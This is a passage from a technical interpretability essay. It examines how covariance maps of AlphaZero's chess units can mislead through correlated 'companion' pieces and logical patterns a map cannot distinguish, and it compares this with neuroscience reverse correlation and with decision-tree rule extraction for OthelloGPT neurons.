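These studies repeat the probes but not the maps, since none of them computes activation-input covariances. Suitable networks do exist. Leela Chess Zero's *Neural network topology* lists 20 blocks with 256 channels among its typical sizes. Leela's extra layers that average over the whole board are inside the residual blocks, after the first convolution, so that convolution can be compared directly with AlphaZero's layer 1. Because channel numbering is arbitrary, anyone repeating the maps would have to check whether the same kinds of unit appear, such as units that group bishops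 with queens, and how many there are. With access to the weights, they could also check every layer-1 name against its filter.

### From a picture to a name

Concluding from the map of channel 10 that the network has an opposing-pawns detector takes four steps, and each can fail even if the earlier ones hold.

1. **The bright pieces are what the unit responds to.** For channel 10, this means that the pawns themselves raise the activation. The rooks in channel 6's map show that a piece can be visible without having any effect on the unit.
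2. **Together, the bright pieces are the pattern the unit detects.** The unit would have to respond to the two pawns facing each other, and not simply to either pawn on its own.
3. **The channel is the right bearer of the label.** The name would have to hold at other squares and in the layers it is meant to cover, and the information should not be spread over many channels of which this is only one.
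4. **The network uses what the channel detects.** Later layers would have to depend on the channel for information about the pawns, so that changing its activation changes the moves or the evaluation in a way that fits the name.

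## Pieces that appear because they accompany others

The first step in naming a unit from its map is to assume that the unit responds to the most solid pieces on the map. The rooks on a1 and a8 in channel 6's layer-1 map show how this assumption can fail. They lie outside the unit's 3×3 window, and *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* attributes them to the openings in which the unit's pattern of pawn, bishop and knight occurs. Rooks are usually still in their corners during the opening. They are companion pieces, which covary with a unit only because they tend to be on the board together with whatever the unit responds to.

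### A check that works only in early layers

The window rules out the rooks whether or not the explanation about openings is right. The 55 squares (of 64) outside it serve as a control, because any piece the map shows there must owe its covariance to something other than a direct effect on the channel. These squares also show how strongly companions can appear on the map. If a rook on a1 has an opacity of 30%, a piece inside the window with the same opacity could also be a companion, so it needs better evidence before it goes into the name.

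The control doesn't show what the rooks accompany. Every unit also receives the board-wide planes, such as castling rights and the number of moves played. Even a layer-1 unit could therefore have rooks and kings on its map because it responds to a castling right. A unit that is more active early in the game would show pieces on their starting squares across the board. The team's explanation is plausible for channel 6, but the maps omit covariances with the board-wide planes, which would help rule out the alternatives.

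In layer 2, the unit at e4 has a larger window, but it still doesn't reach a1 or a8, so rooks on those squares could be ruled out as influences on the unit. From layer 3 on, the window covers the whole board, so this check no longer works. Of the 58 units with published maps, 36 are in layers 3 to 20. They include the later stages of channel 8, where the map alone doesn't show whether the knight on c3 affects the unit or merely accompanies something else.

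### How a piece with no weight gets onto the map

The size of the effect is easy to work out for a linear unit, whose activation is a weighted sum of its inputs:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Each x is one entry of the board input, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. A layer-1 unit has exactly this form before the rectifier, with a weight of zero for everything outside its window. The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so for any input xᵢ

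cov(z, xᵢ) = w₁cov(x₁, xᵢ) + w₂cov(x₂, xᵢ) + … + wₙcov(xₙ, xᵢ).

If Σ is the table of covariances between all pairs of inputs, these equations together become

cov(z, x) = Σw.

One term in each sum is the input's own weight times its own variance, p(1−p). The other terms come from other inputs. If the pieces were uncorrelated, those terms would be zero, and a piece with no weight would have no covariance.

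Suppose a unit depends only on a pawn, with a weight of 1. The pawn is on its square in 20% of positions. A rook is on a1 in 90% of the positions with the pawn and 50% of those without it, or 58% overall. The pawn's variance and its covariance with the unit are both 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Pawn and rook are both present in 18% of positions, so the rook's covariance with the unit is 0.18 − 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.064. The rook therefore appears on the map at 0.064/0.16 = 40% opacity, although its weight is zero.

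For a unit that depends on a single piece, a companion's opacity is how often the companion is present with that piece minus how often the companion is present without it, here 90% − 50%. The opacity doesn't depend on how common the pawn is or how large its weight is.

Multiplying the covariances by the inverse of Σ gives back the weights, since Σ⁻¹Σw = w. The rook's variance is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.2436, and the inverse of a 2×2 table gives

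pawn: (0.2436 × 0.16 − 0.064 × 0.064) / (0.16 × 0.2436 − 0.064²) = 1

rook: (0.16 × 0.064 − 0.064 × 0.16) / (0.16 × 0.2436 − 0.064²) = 0.

The same pawn and rook can produce other misleading maps if the unit's weights are different.

| Weight of pawn | Weight of rook | Covariance with pawn | Covariance with rook | What the map shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.064 | Pawn 100%, rook 40% |
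| 0 | 1 | 0.064 | 0.244 | Pawn 26%, rook 100% |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.147 | 0.015 | Pawn 100%, rook 10% |
| 1 | −0.263 | 0.143 | 0 | Pawn only |

In the third row, the rook lowers the activation, but the map shows it as raising the activation. In the last row, the rook's direct effect and its association with the pawn cancel out, so the rook does not appear on the map. Applying the inverse of Σ recovers the correct weights in all four cases.

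In these examples the piece with the largest weight is the most solid, but that isn't guaranteed. Suppose a unit depends equally on three pawns that occur independently of one another, and each is related to the rook in the way described above. The unit's covariance with each pawn is still 0.16, but its covariance with the rook is the sum of three contributions, 3 × 0.064 = 0.192. The map would show the rook at full opacity and the pawns at 83%. A reader would probably name the unit after the rook, even though only the pawns affect it.

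### Where companion pieces come from

Game phase is probably the largest source of these correlations. Suppose half of a collection's positions come from early in the game and half from later. The pawn is on its square in 36% of the early positions and 4% of the later ones, and the rook is on a1 in 98% of the early positions and 18% of the later ones. Within each half, the pawn and the rook are independent. Over the whole collection, however, the pawn is on its square in 20% of positions, and the rook is on a1 in 90% of positions with the pawn and 50% of those without it. These are the numbers from the first example, so game phase alone can put the rook on the map at 40% opacity.

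The side to move can also make accompanying pieces appear in the map, because the input rotates the board for Black. A rook on a1 in the input is either White's queenside rook or Black's kingside rook, and castling kingside moves only the latter. Channel 6's pattern likewise corresponds to two set-ups on the real board: White's pawn on d3, bishop on e3 and knight on f3, or Black's pawn on e6, bishop on d6 and knight on c6. If one of them is more common, the map also shows the pieces that usually accompany it, in that colour's orientation. In the extreme case, a unit that responds only to Black being the side to move would show a king on b1, where Black's king appears after castling kingside, and a reader might think the unit detects a castled king.

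Another factor is the choice of games. AlphaZero trained on its own games, which differ from grandmaster games in several ways. It chose the first thirty half-moves of each training game partly at random, and in 80% of the games it stopped play early if one side's expected score fell to 5% or less. Its openings were also more varied. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* measures in bits how evenly first moves are spread, where 4.32 would mean that all twenty possible moves are equally likely. The figure was 1.87 for top human players at the end of the twentieth century and between 2.76 and 3.02 for the policies of three trained networks.

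A different mix of openings changes Σ and therefore the map. If the rook were on a1 in 80% of self-play positions with the pawn and 70% of those without it, its opacity would fall from 40% to 10%. The paper gives a good reason for using human games with its probes, which is that a fixed set of positions makes networks from different stages of training comparable. This reason doesn't apply to the covariance maps, which use only the fully trained network. The team could have made a second set of maps from self-play games, so that readers would know to be suspicious of any piece on which the two sets disagreed.

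### The same problem in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have a close relative of the covariance map, called reverse correlation. They show an animal many images or play it many sounds, record when a neuron fires (a "spike"), and average the stimuli that came just before the spikes. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, in *Spike-triggered neural characterization* (2006), describe this spike-triggered average and its pitfalls. The connection to AlphaZero is clear if one rewrites the covariance as

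cov(z, x) = E[z] × (E[zx]/E[z] − E[x]).

The first term in the brackets is the average board with each position weighted by the unit's activation, and the second is the unweighted average board. Scaling the map to its maximum removes the factor E[z]. A covariance map is therefore the first average minus the second, with negative values removed.

The spike-triggered average works well with white noise, in which every pixel varies independently. Natural images and sounds, like grandmaster positions, are full of correlations. Theunissen, David and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating spatio-temporal receptive fields of auditory and visual neurons*, simulated a visual neuron with a known preferred pattern. With natural movies, the neuron's spike-triggered average looked little like that pattern. Multiplying the average by the inverse of the stimulus autocorrelation matrix, which corresponds to Σ⁻¹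 here, gave a result very similar to the true pattern.

They also tested the correction on a real neuron in a monkey's visual cortex, using each estimate to predict the neuron's responses to new natural movies. Predictions from the uncorrected average correlated at 0.48 with the actual responses. A simpler correction, which assumes that the correlation between two points depends only on how far apart they are, raised this to 0.67, and the full correction raised it to 0.84. For chess, only the full correction would make sense, because a king and a rook two files apart are common on g1 and e1 but not on g5 and e5.

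These results are a strong reason to correct covariance maps too, but the correction is guaranteed to work only for linear units. Schwartz and colleagues explain that for a neuron that applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum, the uncorrected average is reliable if the stimuli are spherically symmetric, meaning that any two stimuli of equal length (as vectors) are equally likely. Correcting with the inverse matrix makes the estimate reliable for correlated Gaussian stimuli as well. With other stimuli, the estimate can be wrong no matter how much data there is. In one of their simulations, only one of ten inputs was nonzero at a time, and the estimate was biased towards a single input even though the neuron used a combination. They know of no general fix and recommend control experiments with Gaussian stimuli.

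Chess positions are far from Gaussian, since their inputs are all 0 or 1 and many are almost always 0. Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008) showed in *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* that inputs with asymmetric distributions can bias receptive field estimates even when the inputs are uncorrelated. They correct for this by giving each stimulus a weight that depends on how common it is compared with others of the same length. This requires estimating how likely each stimulus is, and they note that the method may become less effective as the number of inputs grows. Their experiments typically involve ten to a thousand inputs, and AlphaZero has 768 for the current pieces alone.

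A nonlinear response can also make inputs with no influence appear. *Discriminative Learning of Receptive Fields from Responses to Non-Gaussian Stimulus Ensembles* (2014) points out that this can make a receptive field look too large even if no two inputs are correlated, because the inputs may be related in groups of three or more. Suppose two pawns are each on their squares in half of all positions, independently of each other, and a rook is on a1 exactly when both pawns are there or both are missing. The rook has zero covariance with either pawn. A unit that is at 1 when both pawns are there, and at 0 otherwise, has a covariance of 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 with each pawn, and the same covariance with the rook, which has no influence on it. The inverse of Σ can't remove the rook, because Σ contains no correlations between the three pieces.

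Real games are not this contrived, but channel 6 may pose a similar problem. Its pawn, bishop and knight together probably give more information about the opening than the three pieces do separately. If the channel responds only to the full pattern, some correlation with the rooks could remain after the correction.

### Covariances and weights answer different questions

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) argues that covariances can be a better guide than weights to where a signal appears in brain recordings. Suppose one electrode picks up a brain signal s plus an uncorrelated disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and a second electrode picks up only d. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Read as a map of the brain, these weights would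 suggest that the signal was equally strong at both electrodes. The covariance of the recovered signal with the second electrode is zero, which correctly shows that the signal is absent there.

The second electrode is a suppressor variable, an input that carries no information about the target but helps remove irrelevant variation from another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need a person's age to interpret their blood pressure.

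Haufe and colleagues therefore convert weights into "activation patterns". For a single output, the pattern is Σw up to a scale factor, the same quantity that the AlphaZero maps start from. They tested this on simulated data from 64 sensors in an 8×8 grid. The patterns and the plain covariances both correlated with the true location of the signal at 0.96 to 0.99, while three sets of classifier weights reached only 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76. All three sets had large weights in a corner of the grid that contained no signal, because the classifiers used that corner to subtract a disturbance.

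Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, extended the argument to other ways of measuring an input's importance. For a problem with two inputs, they proved that gradients, removing an input and shuffling an input's values all give some importance to a suppressor, whereas the covariance pattern gives it none. Their definition allows an input to be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. If the target is a unit's activation, however, this definition would let the rook on a1 count as important for channel 6.

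The disagreement disappears once it is clear which question is being asked. A brain signal causes the readings at the electrodes, and Haufe and colleagues want to know where that signal shows up. In AlphaZero the pieces cause the activation, and someone naming a unit wants to know which pieces change it. Haufe and colleagues note that the roles of cause and effect switch when an experimenter controls brain activity and measures its effect on behaviour. The corresponding analysis for AlphaZero predicts the activation from the board, which for a linear unit recovers the weights.

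Weights can still mislead a person who wants a short name. The unit described earlier is active only when an opponent's knight has just arrived on e4. Its weights for a knight there now and one position earlier are equal in size but opposite in sign. A reader who looked only at the sizes might think the unit detects knights on e4 in either position, and one who looked only at the covariances would miss the earlier position entirely. Naming the unit correctly requires considering both weights, with their signs, and working out what they compute together.

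Haufe and colleagues also acknowledge that covariance patterns cannot separate correlated brain processes, so the map for one highlights the locations of the other too. They don't consider this a flaw, since the two processes really are statistically related, but they add that no analysis of the data can show whether the correlation is natural or produced by the experiment. It is a flaw for someone naming AlphaZero's units, because the rook on a1 is related to the pattern only through the games people play.

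### Ways to remove companion pieces

The simplest remedy is to hold the supposed pattern fixed. To test whether the rook matters in the first example, one would take only positions with the pawn and compare the unit's mean activation with and without the rook. The pawn is present in 20% of positions and the rook is missing from a tenth of those, so a sample of 1.4 million positions would contain about 28,000 with the pawn and no rook. If the two means are equal, the rook is a companion. This method uses only real positions and also works for nonlinear units. It fails if the companion is almost always present, and a difference in means could still come from a third piece that accompanies the rook.

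Partial covariance handles many pieces at once by measuring how the activation and a piece vary together after subtracting the part of each that all the other inputs predict. For a linear unit, it can be computed from the inverse of Σ. Since Σ depends only on the positions, the inverse would have to be computed only once for all 327,680 units.

In chess, though, Σ has no exact inverse. Each king is always on exactly one square, so any 63 entries of its plane determine the last one. Pawns never stand on the first or eighth rank, so another 32 entries are always zero. At least 34 of the 768 dimensions therefore have no variance, and others have very little. Lesica and colleagues warn that the inverse magnifies these weak dimensions, so noise can dominate the result. Theunissen and colleagues leave out dimensions below a threshold, which they choose by testing how well the estimate predicts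 new data. The same procedure would work for AlphaZero. The calculation should also include the castling rights, the side to move and the earlier positions, since it can only adjust for inputs it contains.

Layer 1 provides a test of the correction, because pieces outside the 3×3 window have no effect there. If the correction works, those pieces should disappear from the map. Whatever remains of them shows how much error the rectifier and the unusual statistics of chess positions cause. Deeper units are less linear, so their errors could be larger, but a correction that failed in layer 1 would be hard to trust in layer 10.

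Separate maps for different parts of the game are cruder but easier to read. In the example with early and late positions, the rook would vanish from both maps. Splitting by move number is better than splitting by the number of pieces, because when that number is fixed, the presence of one piece means another must be missing, which creates new correlations. Separate maps for White to move and Black to move would also separate the two orientations, and their only drawback is that each map uses half of the sample. Neither split helps with pieces that appear together because of a particular opening.

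Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, shuffles the pieces on the first rank, keeping the king between the rooks and placing the bishops on squares of opposite colours. Black gets the mirror image. Only 360 of the 960 starting positions have a rook on a1, so a rook there is no longer a reliable sign of the opening. But whenever White starts with a rook on a1, Black starts with one on a8. Chess960 could therefore separate the two rooks from channel 6's pattern, but it would do little to separate them from each other. Many correlations among pawns would also remain, because the pawns start on their usual squares.

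The drawback is that the network has not trained on such positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) measured how this affects a transformer that had learned to predict Stockfish's moves in standard chess.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
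| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Artificial boards with 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The drop in the middle column exaggerates the problem for Chess960, because a starting position usually has several moves of similar quality. The network still largely handles these positions, whereas its choice of moves collapses on the artificial boards. Whole games of Chess960 are harder. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a smaller transformer playing against other programs was rated 2054 in standard blitz but only 1539 in Chess960.

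Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed the internal representations of such a transformer using 240 expert-labelled Chess960 positions. A probe for knight outposts (secure squares for a knight deep in the opponent's half) was right 83.6% of the time in standard chess and 72.4% in Chess960. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the probe may have learned to rely on companion pieces, which would produce the same drop even if the network represented outposts equally well in both games. A probe trained on Chess960 positions could have distinguished these explanations. Theirs reached 72.5%, which seems to count against the companion-piece explanation, but it had few positions to learn from.

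The same ambiguity would affect Chess960 maps of AlphaZero. If a piece disappeared from a deep unit's map, it might have been a companion, or the unit might work differently in unfamiliar positions. Layer 1 doesn't have this problem, since a unit there computes the same function of its nine squares whatever is on the rest of the board, but pieces outside those squares can already be identified as companions without Chess960.

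Another test, which stays closer to the training data, is to move one piece in a real position and run the network again. For the knight on c3 in channel 8's late maps, the test is whether the activation falls when the knight moves to a nearby square that doesn't attack e4, such as b1. Moving the knight is better than removing it, because removal changes the material balance, and many deep units may respond to that. The seven earlier positions in the input also have to be edited, or the knight would suddenly jump to b1 in the game history. The comparison should include destinations other than b1, in case the unit responds to pieces on their starting squares. If the activation stays the same wherever the knight goes, the unit's name should not include c3.

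## Patterns that a covariance map cannot tell apart

Each covariance relates the unit to one piece at a time, so even a map without any companion pieces doesn't show how the unit's activation depends on combinations of pieces. The name "opposing central pawns" implies that channel 10's activation stays low when only one of the pawns is present, but the map would show the same two pawns if either one were enough to raise it.

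### And, or, and exactly one

Let A and B be two independent inputs, each present in half of all positions. The four possible combinations are then equally common. The table shows the activation of four simple units in each combination and the resulting covariance.

| Unit | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both | Covariance with A, and also with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 |
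| A or B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.125 |
| Exactly one of A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0 |
| Half of A plus half of B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 |

Three of these units have identical maps, and the map of "exactly one" is blank even though A and B completely determine its activation. In every position, the activation for "A or B" equals the activation for "A and B" plus the activation for "exactly one", so their covariances add in the same way. Since "exactly one" has no covariance with either input, "and" and "or" have the same map.

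The correction for companion pieces doesn't help, because A and B are independent and so have no correlation to correct for. It gives each input a weight of 0.5 for "and", "or" and the plain sum.

Few pieces stand on a given square in half of all positions, and at other frequencies the maps for "and" and "or" differ. If my pawn is on its square in 30% of positions and the opponent's in 20%, independently, the opponent's pawn is more solid than mine on the "and" map and less solid on the "or" map. But a reader can't infer the logic from the map, because a unit that adds up the pawns with suitable weights can produce either one.

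A layer-1 unit can't detect when exactly one of two pieces is present, because it applies a rectifier to a weighted sum. If the unit is 0 with neither piece and positive with each piece alone, it must be even higher with both, or at the cap of 15. Later layers can detect this, because each residual block has two convolutions with a rectifier between them. This could help in judging material, for example when only one player still has a queen. Suppose both players have a queen in 60% of positions, neither does in 35%, and only one does in 5%, split evenly between the players. If a unit is 1 in that 5% and 0 otherwise, its covariance with my queen, summed over all squares, is 0.025 − 0.05 × 0.625 = −0.006. The drawing removes negative values, so the queens might not appear.

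Measuring the unit's mean activation separately for each combination, as in the middle columns of the table, would distinguish these patterns. For channel 10, we would sort the positions by whether they contain both pawns, only mine, only the opponent's, or neither. If both pawns are present in 10% of positions and the other frequencies are as above, a sample of 1.4 million has at least 140,000 positions in every group. This would be a small addition to the calculation that produced the maps.

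### Two pieces on one square

The units for types of move are easier to interpret. For example, the maps for channels 23 and 90 show a bishop and a queen on the same square, which must mean "a bishop or a queen" because a square can hold only one piece.

An overlap is also better evidence than two pieces on different squares, because two pieces can't occupy the same square at once and so have a negative covariance there. Suppose a bishop is on f3 in 4% of positions and a queen in 2%, and a unit is 1 when the bishop is there and 0 otherwise. The unit's covariance with the queen is 0 − 0.04 × 0.02 = −0.0008, so the queen would not appear. If a queen does appear on top of a bishop, it must therefore affect the unit itself or accompany some other piece that does.

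Channel 91 combines both cases. Its map shows a bishop and a queen on d5, and a rook and a queen on e3. A square can hold only one piece, so the two pieces on each square must be alternatives, but the channel could require a match on both squares or on just one. The AlphaZero team writes that the channel looks for two patterns, which doesn't settle whether it needs both at once.

Suppose there are two independent inputs, a diagonal mover on d5 in 4% of positions and a straight mover on e3 in 5%. The unit outputs 8 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

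| Condition | Covariance with d5 | Covariance with e3 | Opacity on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.0154 | 0.0152 | d5 100%, e3 99% |
| At least one | 0.292 | 0.365 | d5 80%, e3 100% |

The pictures are similar, but the covariances differ by a factor of about twenty, so the raw numbers could distinguish the patterns. The two pieces are present together in only 0.2% of positions and an activation can't exceed 15. A unit that activates only when both are present therefore can't have a covariance above 0.029 with either, so a covariance of 0.3 would rule out "and".

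The filter could also be used to distinguish these two patterns. If each of the four pieces has a weight of 1, a shift of −1 makes the unit active only when both squares hold a suitable piece, while a shift of 0 makes it active when at least one does.

### Conditions about empty squares

A piece's moves depend on which squares are empty, so a network that computes moves has to combine the piece's position with whether other squares are empty. Suppose my rook is on e3 in 5% of positions and e4 is empty in 60%, independently. One unit is active when the rook is on e3, another when both the rook is on e3 and e4 is empty, and a third when either the rook is on e3 or e4 is empty. Their covariances with the rook on e3 are 0.048, 0.029 and 0.019. The drawing removes the negative covariances with pieces on e4, so all three maps show a single, fully solid rook.

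A second board for negative values would separate the unit that ignores e4 from the other two. It still wouldn't distinguish "rook and empty" from "rook or empty", which is the same problem as with A and B. Distinguishing those requires a method that tests combinations and treats an empty square as its own feature.

### A rule found by hand

Such a method exists for Othello. Players take turns placing a disc on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies a 25-million-parameter transformer trained on random games to predict legal moves. OthelloGPT receives only the list of moves, not the board, but more than 99% of its predictions are legal. Earlier researchers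 found that linear probes can recover the board state from its activations, classifying each square as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move.

Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) first proposed describing OthelloGPT's neurons by rules. One case study from their project, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, examines a neuron in layer 1. When a player has just moved to A4, this neuron pushes the network's internal board towards "theirs" for B4, C4 and D4, the next three squares in a line. At first the rule seemed to be "A4 was just played".

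In six of 50 games the neuron was inactive when a player moved to A4, and in each of those games B4 or C4 was still empty. In another seven games B4 or C4 was "mine", and the neuron was active anyway. In those games it pushed the internal board the wrong way, and the network took longer to reach the right answer. The improved rule is therefore "A4 was just played, and B4 is not empty, and C4 is not empty". The evidence for the B4 condition is good, and the case study also traces it to an earlier neuron that blocks this one. The C4 condition depends on only one game in which C4 was the empty square.

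Working in the opposite direction, Lin and colleagues listed the 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal and searched for neurons that were active exactly when at least one of a group of patterns was present. They found 610 neurons with an F1 score above 0.99, which means that each was active in nearly all positions with a pattern from its group and in very few without one. Such a neuron computes an "or" of several patterns, each of which is an "and" of conditions on individual squares.

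Ablating these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and barely changed the other moves. Ablating them in layer 7, the last layer, raised the probability by 15%, because the neurons there match the same kind of pattern but suppress the move. So even a perfect rule for when a neuron is active isn't enough to determine how the neuron affects the output.

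### Decision trees

Singh and colleagues automated the search. They described each position by 320 yes/no inputs: whether each of the 64 squares is mine, theirs or empty (192 inputs), which square was played last (64), and which discs have just changed colour (64). For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation. The tree checks one input, follows the "yes" or "no" branch, checks another input there, and so on. Each tree makes up to four checks in a row, so it has at most 16 endpoints. Each endpoint predicts the neuron's average activation over the positions that reach it. They used 6,000 games and required at least 50 examples at every endpoint.

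Trees can separate "and" from "or" because each branch handles the second input separately. If a tree splits on A first, B affects the output of the unit "A and B" only when A is present, and the output of "A or B" only when A is absent.

To turn a tree into a rule, Singh and colleagues divide its endpoints into high and low groups, using a threshold that makes each group as uniform as possible. They join the conditions along each path to a high endpoint with "and", then join these paths with "or" to form the full rule. The tree for "A or B" gives "A or (not A and B)", which simplifies to "A or B". Their program does some of this simplification automatically, such as replacing "not theirs and not empty" with "mine".

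One kind of rule they look for is "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". These squares are adjacent on a diagonal, so when the rule holds, placing my disc on C0 would trap the one on D1.

Trees predicted activations better than lasso, a linear regression that sets most weights to zero. This matters for covariance maps because even a perfectly corrected map can't contain more than a linear unit does. For example, if each of the three conditions in the rule above held independently in a third of positions, the best linear prediction would explain 3/13, or 23%, of the variation in a neuron that follows the rule exactly, while a tree with three checks would explain all of it.

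In layer 5 (counting from 0), trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Singh and colleagues also compared the inputs each method selected with those indicated by the neuron's incoming weights. Trees agreed with the weights better than either lasso or RIPPER, a classic rule-learning program.

Like covariance maps, however, trees can miss a pattern when none of its inputs correlates with the activation on its own. A standard algorithm chooses each split to reduce the variance as much as possible, and splitting on a 0/1 input reduces it by p(1−p)(m₁ − m₀)². This is the squared correlation times the variance of the activation, so the first split is always on the input with the strongest correlation, positive or negative. For "exactly one of A and B", both correlations are zero, so splitting on either input first doesn't reduce the variance. If the algorithm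 happens to split on A, it will split on B next.

Another approach is to search through formulas directly. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) builds labels from concepts with "and", "or" and "not", adding one concept at a time and keeping the ten best formulas at each step. It scores each formula by the number of places where both the formula and the neuron are active, divided by the number where at least one is. This score does distinguish "and" from "or": for the unit "A and B", the right label scores 1 and "A or B" scores 1/3. But *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that such a search may miss the best formula, and that these methods usually allow each concept only once per formula. That excludes "exactly one of A and B", which needs both concepts twice: "A and not B, or B and not A". A tree has no such restriction, since it can check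 B in both branches.

### Whether the network depends on the rules

A rule that predicts a neuron's activation may still describe something the network doesn't use. To test for this, Singh and colleagues replaced the well-predicted neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activation, performance fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

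A more specific test covered the 60 squares on which a player can move. For each square, they chose two three-square patterns that make the move legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column, at the same distance from the centre. They picked one at random as the target, found the neurons whose rules match it, and set those neurons to zero. They did this in positions with only the target pattern and, as a control, in positions with only the other one. The move is legal in both cases, so if the neurons merely promoted the move regardless of pattern, zeroing them would have the same effect in both.

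The next table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block.

| Effect of ablation | Target pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Share of cases where it falls below 10% of its original value | 0.344 | 0.079 |
| Below 5% | 0.239 | 0.040 |
| Below 1% | 0.077 | 0.0076 |

On the strictest measure, the effect is ten times as large for the target pattern, which is good evidence that the neurons are specific to it. The paper's summary gives a five- to tenfold difference, but the average drop in probability is only twice as large. When the squares around the centre are included, the strictest measure falls to 0.058 against 0.015. Even in the best case, the move keeps more than 1% of its original probability 92% of the time, so the network must have other ways to recognise that the move is legal, as Singh and colleagues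 also conclude.

The control mainly tests whether the rules are right. If a neuron's rule is right, the neuron should be nearly inactive in the control positions, so setting it to zero should change little. The evidence that the network uses the neurons comes from the target positions.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Jim Maar, 2025) reports a related test that failed, using rules about which discs change colour. Maar assigned a neuron to a rule if its mean activation was at least 0.17 higher when the rule held. In each position, the test left the neurons whose rules applied unchanged and fixed all others at their average activation. In most layers this predicted the colour changes no better than fixing every neuron. Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons follow readable rules, but mentions a possible bug and says the criterion could have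 been stricter. The criterion is a real problem. A difference in means barely penalises labels that are too narrow, so poor labels may have caused the failure. Trees at least have to predict the whole range of a neuron's activations.

### Rules for sparse features

If a neuron mixes several unrelated patterns, no short rule will fit it. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore fitted decision trees to sparse features instead of neurons, in a six-layer transformer for 6×6 Othello. Zhang used transcoders to extract features from the calculation that each layer adds, and sparse autoencoders to extract them from the running total that the layers pass on. The trees could use about 700 yes/no descriptions of the game, including earlier moves, the directions in which discs changed colour, and the number of legal moves.

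| Layer | Transcoder features with F1 above 0.99 | Above 0.90 | Autoencoder features with F1 above 0.99 | Above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 85% | 35.8% | 50% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 76% | 28.2% | 61% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 68% | 20.7% | 64% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 49% | 15.4% | 64% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 58% | 10.2% | 59% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 71% | 6.8% | 43% |

Zhang concludes that features become harder to describe with depth. This is clear at the strict threshold, but at the looser threshold of 0.90, the share of transcoder features with good fits rises again in the last two layers. Zhang adds that most of the good fits in layer 5 come from deep trees that are hard for people to understand. This is a fair objection to the looser threshold, since these trees may use up to ten checks in a row. The near-perfect rules in layer 0 are often very simple, such as "nobody has played on square 8 yet".

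The scores may also overstate how well the rules work on ordinary positions. Zhang fitted the trees to samples with about as many active cases as inactive ones. On such a sample, a rule that catches 99% of active cases and wrongly includes 1% of inactive ones has an F1 of 0.99. If the feature is active in 1% of ordinary positions, half of the rule's hits there are wrong, and its F1 is 0.66.

To find out why single trees fit some features poorly, Zhang also tried random forests, which combine 100 trees. For 13% of transcoder features and 20% of autoencoder features, neither a single tree nor a forest reached an F1 of 0.9. Zhang attributes this to the 700 descriptions not including the right concepts.

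Interventions suggest that the network uses some of the features. Zhang swapped the activations of two layer-0 features, "the last move was on square 32" and "the last move was on square 18". The total probability of moves legal only after a move to 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and that of moves legal only after a move to 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. In layer 4, zeroing nine features about an opponent's disc on square 8 raised the probability of a move that would be legal without that disc, from 0.02% to 7.4%. Zeroing an unrelated feature had no such effect, but neither did the disc intervention in layers 2 and 3. All six of Zhang's experiments use a single game, so they show that such effects can occur but not how common they are.

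### Applying trees to AlphaZero

Nobody appears to have fitted such trees to AlphaZero's units, and parts of the Othello method would need to change. A tree that makes only four checks in a row can't capture a long conjunction, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Even in Othello, a move that traps three discs in a line depends on five squares. Channel 6's supposed pattern in AlphaZero has three pieces and six empty squares, so it needs nine checks. It would need many more if the tree could use only the piece planes, because confirming that a single square is empty would take twelve checks, one for each type of piece in each colour.

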